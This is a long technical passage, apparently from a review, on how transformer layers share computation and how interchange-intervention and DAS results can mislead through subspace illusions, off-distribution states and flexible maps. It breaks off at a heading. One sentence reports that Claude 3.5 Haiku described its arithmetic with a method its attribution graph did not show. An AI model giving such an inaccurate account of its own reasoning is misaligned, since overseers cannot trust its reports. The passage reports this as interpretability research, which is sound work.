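Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the contributions of later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though the second-half layers were about as important for the final prediction. The second-half layers seem to make mostly independent adjustments to the model's choice of next token. Skipping one of them only at earlier tokens had almost no effect at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

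Other measurements also change near the middle of the model. The layers' contributions shrink relative to the residual stream and start to strengthen what is already there, whereas many earlier layers partly erase it. The logit lens converts an intermediate state directly into a prediction, and these predictions also start to match the model's final output.

If this holds generally, most of a model's step-by-step computation has to happen in its first half. But the experiment skipped one layer at a time, so it could miss a later step that depends on several earlier layers if the model can do without any single one of them. A more targeted version of the test found scattered pairs of layers in which one builds directly on the other, including some pairs whose layers were far apart.

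### Whether harder problems use more layers

A model that works through a problem one step per layer should need more layers for a problem with more steps. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computation:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score is the average layer number, with each layer *l* weighted by its effect $e_l$. If only layers 10 and 30 matter, the score is 20 when their effects are equal and 25 when layer 30 has three times the effect of layer 10. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. In another experiment, individual tokens' states were erased at different depths while Llama 3.1 8B did a short calculation. All the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model, and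 none did after that. A model doing one operation after another would have needed the later numbers at deeper layers.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these measurements to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, including versions that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The table gives the share of layers before each model switches from erasing to strengthening, measured on GSM8K.

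| Size | Layers | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The two smallest base models are versions specialized for mathematics. The share doesn't grow consistently with size, and the reasoning models don't use more of their depth than the instruction-tuned ones. Hu and colleagues also found little difference between common-sense questions, GSM8K and competition mathematics, but the measurements are too noisy to rule out a moderate one. For example, one measure based on the logit lens put the change in the smallest reasoning model 7% of the way through its layers on GSM8K and 89% on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

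More controlled problems give a different result. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used short stories about families, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with one word. The stories contain no irrelevant details, so the difficulty depends on the number of relationships in the chain, which ranges from two to ten.

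Using the logit lens, Curth and colleagues found that the right answer emerged several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones in several of the larger models they tested, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did the task badly, and a model that can't follow a long chain wouldn't be expected to use more layers on it. Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original state at a single token and layer. This showed that models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain was longer. They call the evidence from pretrained models limited, and the largest one they tested had 14 billion parameters.

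The evidence was clearer after they trained models on the family task, and clearest when this training didn't try to preserve the models' general language ability. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models they trained from scratch on math problems used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly didn't have this effect.

This may be one reason that results from toy models carry over poorly. A network that learns only one task can devote its layers to the steps of that task, while a general language model has to use the same layers for every task. But narrow training doesn't guarantee ordered steps. The 10-layer base-conversion networks described earlier had enough layers for the textbook stages but didn't use those stages.

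### Whether deeper models add new steps

Llama 3.1 has 32 layers in its 8-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version. The extra layers could perform new steps or the same steps more gradually. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. This suggests that the larger model performs the same steps more gradually. If it had kept the smaller model's steps and added new ones after them, its early layers should have matched the smaller model's one for one.

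Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three ways a model could use more layers:

- **Composition:** added layers compute new, higher-level results from those below.
- **Smooth refinement:** each layer takes a small step along a smooth path, and more layers allow smaller steps.
- **Averaging:** many layers make similar but noisy estimates, and their errors partly cancel.

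In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the middle layers turned the residual vector by small, similar angles for 99.6% of tokens. These angles were roughly inversely proportional to model depth, which counts against composition. Successive layers also pushed the vector in nearly unrelated directions, so it probably doesn't follow a smooth path.

Liu and colleagues then estimated how depth affects prediction error. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from models that DeepMind had trained with different widths *m*, depths $\ell$ and amounts of data *D*:

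$$L = L_0 + a\,m^{-\alpha} + b\,\ell^{-\beta} + c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

$L_0$ is the error that no model could avoid, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The exponent for depth, $\beta$, was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the error that depends on depth. Averaging predicts an exponent of 1, because the average of $\ell$ independent estimates has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and the loss near its minimum grows with the square of that error, giving $1/\ell$. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate deeper ones. The exponent was near 3, once training had finished, when the deeper network's layers followed a smooth process, and near 1 when its layers were unrelated.

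Averaging fits these results well, but layers that turn a vector by the same angle can still do different jobs. The copying experiment in Llama 2 showed that middle layers aren't interchangeable, even though they share a form of representation. The formula also describes the average loss over all tokens, so a multi-step computation that a model rarely needs would hardly affect that average. Liu and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of similar layers perform different functions.

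They looked for such groups of layers by causal tracing, using the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored one internal state at a time. They tried this on six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but only the largest produced a usable result, because the others gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise. In the largest model, restoring states at the landmark's tokens helped recover "Seattle" in an earlier group of layers, and restoring states at "downtown" helped in a later group.

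The claim that these groups grow with depth comes from comparing this one result with published traces of three other models, which had 28, 44 and 48 layers. Each group seemed to cover a similar share of the layers in every model. This evidence is fairly thin because the models came from different families. A wide group also doesn't show that many layers repeat the same work. Restoring a state restores everything that earlier layers wrote to it, so the swap can keep working at layers well past the one that did the computation. Liu and colleagues interpret the uneven results within each group as a sign of noisy repetition, but the noise that remained at the other tokens could also have caused the unevenness.

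If they are right, an 80-layer model might run about as many steps as a 40-layer one, so large models may be easier to explain than their number of layers suggests.

### Evidence for distinct stages

Even the deletion experiments suggested that different layers do different work. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and names, the next ones build features of the context, layers after the midpoint turn those features into candidate predictions, and the last layers remove candidates that no longer fit. They warned that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that the model may process particular kinds of tokens differently.

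Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found a sharper boundary in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They asked the models questions such as "What month is two months from March?" and changed internal states in two ways. To alter the input, they took the average difference between the model's states for two months and added it at the month's token. To alter the answer, they added the difference between the average last-token states for two predicted answers. Altering the input worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and altering the answer worked in the last third. Questions about days of the week and clock times showed the same pattern.

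This shows that the models process their input before they form a prediction, but any model that reads a question before answering it would probably show the same two phases. The phases are also too broad to be steps of an algorithm. In the earlier study of months, Llama-3.1-8B added two numbers and then converted the sum into a month, and a boundary between "input" and "answer" can't show those operations.

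Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that abstract rules form mostly in the middle layers. They gave a model sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. Probes trained to recognize patterns in one vocabulary worked best on the other when applied to the middle layers, where it was also harder to tell which word the model had just read.

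They also scored attention heads by whether they mainly combined information or preserved it. In Qwen3-8B, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing combining heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing preserving heads reduced it least. The score therefore identifies heads that matter, but it uses only the strength of each head's output, not its direction, so it can't show what rule a head computes or which earlier result it uses.

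Research on belief tracking provides better evidence against the claim that extra depth only refines predictions. In Llama-3-70B, the lookup that turns a drink's label into the drink itself happens about two-thirds of the way through the model. In the closely related Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found little dependence between layers at that depth. Both results could be correct, since they come from different tasks, and a lookup shared by several layers could still work without any one of them. At a minimum, large models can perform some steps in order in the second half of their layers.

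### Self-repair and joint interventions

Later layers can make up for a deleted component, as the backup heads described earlier do. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can hide most of what a component contributes. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 5 points, with head A contributing 3 and the rest of the model 2. Head B, in a later layer, normally contributes nothing but adds 2.4 points when A is deleted, so deleting A reduces the lead by only 0.6 points.

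| Removed | From A | From B | From the rest | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| A | 0 | 2.4 | 2 | 4.4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Removing head A lowers the lead by only 0.6, so a researcher who tested heads one at a time would underestimate A's contribution by a factor of five. Head B would seem to do nothing. Removing both lowers the lead by 3, whereas the effects of removing each separately add up to only 0.6. The researcher could also measure A's normal contribution by removing A while holding B's output at its original value.

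Self-repair makes the layer-skipping experiments harder to interpret, because a model can still work without a layer it normally relies on. It is a weaker objection to the finding that layers in the second half of Llama depend little on one another. If later layers had compensated for a missing one, their contributions would have changed, and the experiment measured how much those contributions changed.

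*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing components of a real model together can have a different effect from the sum of changing each one separately. In one test, on gender bias, the researchers give the model the prompt "The technician told the customer that she" and replace selected internal states with those from the same prompt ending in "he". They then measure how this changes the relative probability of a continuation that fits the stereotype and one that doesn't. For some pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, changing both had a larger effect than the sum of the separate changes, and for others it had a smaller one.

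Large models have too many combinations of components to test each one. A model with 5,120 attention heads, such as Chinchilla, has about 13 million pairs and 22 billion groups of three. Yan and colleagues instead give each component a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its state to replace. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to increase the effect, while a penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1 and limits how many components remain. On GPT-2 Medium, this was 229 times faster than repeatedly adding the most useful remaining component, and it performed almost as well. The method finds components that have a large effect together, but it doesn't show what each contributes or whether one feeds into another.

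### Steps that take several layers or several words

If a model spreads one step of a computation over many layers, an explanation should treat those layers as a single unit. Suppose ten layers each add 1 to a variable in the source run and 0 in the base run. Copying one layer's output from source to base would raise the variable from 0 to 1, which might not change the answer. Copying the residual stream after the fifth layer would transfer 5, and copying it after the tenth would transfer the full 10. The success rate of copying the residual stream should therefore rise gradually across the group, whereas it should jump if the step happens in one layer.

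Interchange interventions on the residual stream can therefore still find a variable that no single layer computes. The standard set out earlier allows this, because a variable can span several layers. Researchers could then test whether one group of layers uses the result of the previous group. They would no longer look for a separate operation at every layer, but such operations may not exist if averaging is common.

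A model can also spread a computation over the text it writes. Asked for 4 × 28 + 15, it might first write that 4 × 28 is 112 and then add 15 to get 127. A result that appears at layer 60 can reach layer 61 at later tokens, but it can't reach their layer 10 directly. Writing the result out makes it input to the first layer, so all the layers can work on it.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is how written reasoning makes up for the lack of composition inside a single pass. Their finding that the second half of the layers barely affects later tokens fits this explanation, because the text was fixed in that experiment and those layers couldn't influence which words came next. Hu and colleagues similarly attribute the reasoning models' better performance to longer text, but they infer this from finding no deeper processing of each token and didn't test the text itself.

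The intermediate variables of a long solution may therefore sit in the written lines, where they are easy to read and edit. A researcher could change 112 to 113 and see whether the model now answers 128. If it still answers 127, it has either recalculated the product or worked out the answer before writing the line. This test is necessary because a written step can misrepresent the model's computation, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when its attribution graph showed a different method. An answer of 128 would show only that the model uses the line. Researchers would still need to look inside the layers to explain how the model got 112 from 4 × 28.

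## Experiments on whether interventions mislead

An intervention can have the predicted effect even if the model doesn't normally work the way the researcher proposes. It may activate a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs, or create an off-distribution state, which no ordinary input would produce. A good score can also be partly luck if there are few test pairs.

### Borrowing an effect from an idle direction

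Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the subspace illusion with a network that copies a number from its input to its output through three hidden neurons:

- The first neuron holds the number, but the output ignores this neuron.
- The second is always 0, but the output would count it twice.
- The third holds the number, and the output adds it.

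An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Only the third neuron contributes to the output.

Now take 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and look only at the first two neurons, which hold (1, 0) and (5, 0). Swapping both has no effect on the output. But suppose a search picks the diagonal direction between them, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the swap gives

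$$(1,0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3,2)$$

The second neuron now holds 2, a value it never has on any input, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

| Part swapped from source to base | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First two neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first two neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal would get perfect IIA on every pair of inputs, although neither neuron plays any part in the normal computation. It combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect, with a dormant one, which could have an effect but normally doesn't vary. If the learned direction is at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected one, the swap changes the dormant part in proportion to $\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for large effects will favor an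 equal mixture. Larger subspaces can have the same problem, because adding directions that hardly vary between the inputs barely changes the swap.

### The illusion in GPT-2

MLPs are a likely place for this to happen. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has four times as many neurons, so at least 2,304 directions in an MLP's activity have no effect on what it adds to the stream.

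Makelov and colleagues used the sentences about Mary and John, for which the model's attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name. They trained one DAS direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, then tested both on new names and a new template. Each base sentence differed from its source only in the order of the names. The table shows what percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong one each swap removed, and how often the wrong name came out ahead. If a swap removed more than 100% of the lead, the wrong name was ahead on average.

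| Part swapped | Lead removed | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned MLP direction removed almost half of the lead, but swapping the whole MLP slightly increased it. As in the copying network, most of the direction's effect depended on a part that can't affect the output by itself.

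Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on the neurons of an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the lead even more than the original direction did. The effect therefore seems to depend more on where the MLP is, between the heads that write the position and those that read it, than on what it has learned.

The residual-stream direction did much better, keeping most of its effect when the ignored part was removed. Only the heads already known to write the position changed their contribution along this direction when the order of the names changed. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, as the Alpaca study did, and checking more than the final output.

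They also tested 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Swapping activations along one learned direction in an MLP often made the model give one landmark's city for the other, while swapping the MLP's whole activation did almost nothing. They proved that each swap along a direction is equivalent to a small edit to the MLP's weights. This could explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

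### Objections to calling it an illusion

The reply from the group behind DAS addressed the paper's first version, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023). Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, consider these effects real facts about how networks represent information. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper.)

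They argue that the check for parts that don't affect the output can reject a good direction. In the copying network, raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the third neuron's direction has a part that doesn't affect the output. Removing that part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

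That figure depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to length 1, which they say would make the supposed illusion larger. In this network, rescaling makes it smaller. The output becomes 5, and the third neuron passes the check. But the misleading diagonal then passes too, because the output depends on only one direction. The copying network is therefore a poor test of the check, with or without rescaling.

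The broader point is still sound. States naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a learned direction can include some of that variation and still be useful. The comparison with swapping the whole MLP is harder to dismiss, because that swap transfers everything the MLP computed from the source.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of preferences, so they think it failed to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues respond that several heads share this job, so changing one component may not reverse the answer. But a researcher who used IIA would probably not have mistaken 4% for a discovery. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments on GPT-2 Small, DAS found the right place. IIA was 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% in the stream leaving it.

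In the experiment on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair, so a direction that always produces the source's answer would succeed. Wu and colleagues would expect such a direction to fail on other facts. Makelov and colleagues agree that the illusion is probably strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They still expect it to be common, because circuits often pass information through the residual stream, past MLPs that the circuits don't use, but their argument is informal.

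Both groups agree that a swap can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but they disagree about what that shows. Such a swap may help someone control the model, but it isn't evidence of the algorithm the model normally runs.

### Deciding what counts as an intervention

A more general difficulty is telling whether an experiment changed only the intended variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she expects that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. If she accepts only experiments that leave A unchanged, no result can prove her wrong.

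Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if a rule for matching actions to interventions meets four reasonable requirements, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also passes every interventional test. One requirement is that an action that behaves exactly like an intervention should count as that intervention. Avoiding this result means giving up a requirement, for example by counting only the simplest of the actions that set a variable as an intervention on it.

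The same problem can arise with patching. If researchers call a swap faithful when it supports their proposed circuit and illusory when it doesn't, no result can count against the circuit, so they need to decide beforehand what a valid swap is.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a fixed standard for judging each learned direction, which is the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of swapping a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. In the copying network, swapping the diagonal (1, 1) of the first two neurons raises the output by 4 and swapping the other diagonal, (1, −1), lowers it by 4, so swapping both neurons has no effect. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the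 state has an opposing effect, and this can happen even if the direction doesn't isolate the variable well.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. On almost all tasks, intervening on DAS directions had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the DAS direction moved the model's preference three times as far as replacing the review did.

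DAS is normally trained to favor any change that makes the predicted answer more likely. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess effect disappeared. Earlier in the network, standard DAS also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state at most places, including some where replacing the whole state had no significant effect. Much of this came from changing which positions the attention heads attended to.

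These tests all used the residual stream, so searching there doesn't fully solve the problem. The "faithful" direction in GPT-2 Small also had a somewhat larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), possibly for the same reason.

The comparison is fair in these tasks because the predicted answer is the source's own answer. It is less fair for the position of the correct option in the multiple-choice benchmark, because a late whole-state swap also transfers the source's answer letter, which is the wrong answer for that test. The higher DAS scores for position are therefore not suspicious in themselves.

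### States that no input produces

A swap can also create an unnatural state when every direction involved is in normal use. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, so that (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0) are both natural. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 0.9) with that of (0.9, 0) gives (0.9, 0.9), whose distance from the origin is

$$\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.27$$

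Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that enough swaps of this kind will produce unnatural states unless the natural region is a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes. In such a box, every combination of individually allowed values is also allowed.

Grant and colleagues then looked for such divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces as in the Alpaca study. They measured how far one set of states would have to move to match another. In all three cases, the altered states were farther from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. They also cite work that made larger changes, multiplying feature values by up to 15.

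Some divergence is unavoidable, since an interchange intervention is meant to make part of the state disagree with the input. Grant and colleagues consider divergence harmless if the rest of the network responds as it would have without it. For example, if later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, a swap that changes 0.5 to an unusually large 3 is harmless.

Divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted answer. Suppose a later neuron fires only when the two coordinates above add up to more than 1.5. Their sum is at most 1.41 in natural states, so the neuron normally never fires, but the patched state has a sum of 1.8 and activates it. If the neuron makes the predicted answer more likely, the swap will seem to confirm the hypothesis. The subspace illusion is an example, because it moves a dormant direction away from its usual value.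 Divergence can also change behavior that the experiment doesn't measure.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change that does not affect the final answer may still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about what that layer computes.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search that keeps patched states closer to natural ones. In the Alpaca experiment, the penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy, which suggests that the original result didn't depend on how unnatural the states were. In small networks trained on synthetic tasks, a version that penalized divergence only in the directions that affect behavior also made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. They call the method an initial step. A state close to natural ones can still cross a threshold that activates a hidden pathway, so reducing the distance doesn't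 guarantee that an intervention is harmless.

### Interventions that build on one another

This problem could be worse for the tests that a layer-by-layer algorithm needs. If the first swap in a recursive interchange intervention creates an unnatural state, later layers may process it unusually, and the second swap would then carry the result into another run. Combining values from several sources could also increase the distance. In the example above, mixing two coordinates of 0.9 gives 1.27, three gives 1.56, and four gives 1.80.

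The claim that errors build up over a chain of swaps is an inference, not an experimental result. The network could instead reduce the divergence from natural states, because transformers rescale their states at every layer and self-repair can restore a lost contribution. Researchers could test this by measuring, after each swap, how far the states at later layers are from natural states with the same variable values.

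The belief-tracking study is less exposed to this problem than studies that swap subspaces, because it mostly replaced whole vectors, each taken from a real run. But inserting a vector from one story among the tokens of another could still produce an unnatural combination.

### How certain a score is

Studies often report IIA without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides ways to calculate one. If a researcher chooses *n* random pairs in advance, then with 95% confidence the measured score is within

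$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 100 pairs this is 0.14, so a score of 0.90 could mean anything from 0.76 to 1. The formula works for any score between 0 and 1 and is therefore cautious. For a simple count of successes, an exact calculation narrows the range to between 0.82 and 0.95. To get within 0.02 by the general formula, a researcher would need about 4,600 pairs.

The formula doesn't apply if a researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, because they are then more likely to stop on a lucky run. Asiaee gives a wider margin that holds however often the researcher checks. Testing many sites creates a similar problem. Suppose 200 sites all have a true IIA of 0.50, and a researcher tests each on 100 pairs. If the errors are independent across sites, the best site will typically score about 0.64 by luck. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5%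 chance of error by the number of sites, which gives the last column below.

| Pairs per site | One site, checked once | One site, checked after every pair | 200 sites, each checked once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.14 | ±0.26 | ±0.21 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.09 | ±0.07 |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.03 | ±0.02 |

A researcher can avoid this correction by choosing the best site on one set of pairs and testing it on a new set. Testing on new pairs also helps with DAS, which searches a huge number of directions within each site.

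One of Asiaee's other methods narrows the margin when scores vary little, and in his experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the basic method. Another finds failures more efficiently by letting researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, then corrects the average by giving those swaps less weight. For example, if researchers test a swap four times as often as planned, each result counts a quarter as much.

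The margin applies only to the kinds of input and intervention the researcher sampled. In Asiaee's example, a high score when each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped is little evidence of what happens at 50%, when many variables change at once. He ran experiments on the circuit for names in GPT-2 Small and on networks that classify handwritten digits. He confirmed some high scores but found that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

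More test pairs make a score more precise, but they don't show why the intervention worked. The diagonal in the copying network gives the predicted output on every pair, so testing it on 10,000 pairs would put its IIA between 0.99 and 1.

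## Proofs about what a successful alignment implies

A perfect score can also come from the alignment map. DAS uses a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, and a more flexible map can perform part of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that solves hierarchical equality using two internal values. The first, $D_1$, records whether the first two objects match. The second, $D_2$, is the final answer, computed from all four objects in a single step, and the output copies it. The output therefore does not depend on $D_1$, and nothing in the circuit records whether the last two objects match.

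The equality algorithm still fits this circuit perfectly if the map defines the algorithm's variables as

$$\textit{left} = D_1, \qquad \textit{right} = (D_1 = D_2)$$

We undo the map by setting $D_2$ to true when *left* equals *right* and to false otherwise. The table shows the result for the base (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F) from the earlier example.

| Run | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | *left* | *right* | Output |
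|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | true | false | false |
| Source | false | false | false | true | false |
| Base with the source's *left* | false | true | false | false | true |

The output changes to true, as the algorithm predicts, but replacing $D_1$ alone would have changed nothing. The output changes because undoing the map compares *left* with *right* and puts the result in $D_2$.

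### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues proved that maps like this exist very generally. Take any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five assumptions. There is then a set of invertible maps, one for each layer, under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
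2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that makes the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order of depth, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

The proof builds the maps one layer at a time. For example, if a layer has only two coordinates and the algorithm has one variable there, the map gives every input its own number and writes it into both coordinates. If the base (A, A, B, C) is number 7 and the source (D, D, F, F) is number 20, their states become (7, 7) and (20, 20). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (20, 7).

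No ordinary input produces (20, 7), so the map can convert it back into any state not already taken. The pair also identifies both inputs, which determine the algorithm's answer after this swap. The map therefore converts (20, 7) into a state that makes the network give that answer, which is "false" for the equality algorithm and "true" for the rival that stores only the first object's identity. Each algorithm gets its own map and a perfect IIA, even though the two give different answers after this swap.

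The third assumption guarantees that a suitable state exists. Small changes to a state change the network's output only slightly, so infinitely many nearby states give the same answer, and the map never runs out of states to use. In effect, the map stores the right answer for every possible swap. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct up to that layer and be able to give every answer afterwards.

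### How realistic the assumptions are

The first assumption holds for text and digital images but fails in theory for continuous inputs, including the objects in the hierarchical equality experiments.

The second condition is plausible but harder to check. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights meet it with probability 1 if their arithmetic is exact. Their proof covers the states at all token positions together. They only conjecture that the result holds for a single position, where most studies of large models intervene. For trained networks, the evidence is empirical. In ten tests of a small equality network, each with 1.28 million inputs, no two inputs had the same state. But some states were very close together. The smallest distance found between states in the third layer was about 0.0003, compared with about 0.085 between inputs.

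Some language models may violate the third assumption, because the matrix that produces their output scores can prevent certain tokens from ever getting the highest score. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this is rare in practice. The fourth assumption mainly rules out algorithms that are too long or too wide for the model. For example, an 80-layer model couldn't hold a chain of 100 variables that each need their own layer.

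The fifth assumption is the least realistic for a whole task, because even capable models make some mistakes. But researchers often discard the examples a model gets wrong, so the assumption holds for the inputs they test.

The proof also relies on numbers with unlimited precision. A 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, so it can't have a different value for each of the $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Ten such coordinates together could, and each variable in Alpaca occupied a few hundred coordinates. Limited precision therefore rules out the exact construction in the proof, but not the underlying problem.

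### Flexible maps in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find one. To test whether training can, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps. Every step in these networks can be undone exactly, and adding layers makes them more flexible.

They started with the small network trained on hierarchical equality. IIA falls in the third layer when the map is a rotation, but with a ten-layer reversible network as the map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. As explained earlier, nothing after the third layer can compare *left* with *right*. If a swap in that layer still gives the right answer for every combination of *left* and *right*, the map must be making the comparison, as it did in the small circuit. The drop with rotations was useful evidence about where the network compares the two pairs, and the more flexible map removed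 that evidence.

Flexible maps also scored well on networks that couldn't do the task. In a small network for the equality task with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network violates the fifth assumption. The result shows that a map can learn much of the task from the swaps it trains on.

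The language-model experiments tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the sentences in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% in models of every size before any training. After training, it was lower in the two small models, possibly because their states had become too similar for the map to separate. Because IIA with these maps can be higher before training than after, it can't be a measure of how well a model has learned the algorithm.

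Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so a rotation may also learn part of the task.

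Other results show that flexible maps have limits. No map aligned the equality network with the rival algorithm that stores the first object's identity, and IIA stayed near 50% in every layer. According to the theorem, a perfect map for this rival should exist if we set aside the continuous inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that their map could fit 1,000 training swaps with an IIA above 0.99, but with 1.28 million swaps its IIA stayed below 0.55 even on the training data, apparently because it didn't have the capacity to memorize that many answers. So the flexible map distinguished the two algorithms in practice, but a larger one might not.

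The maps for the language models also failed when the test sentences contained only names absent from training. The perfect scores came from new sentences with familiar names.

### Choosing between linear and flexible maps

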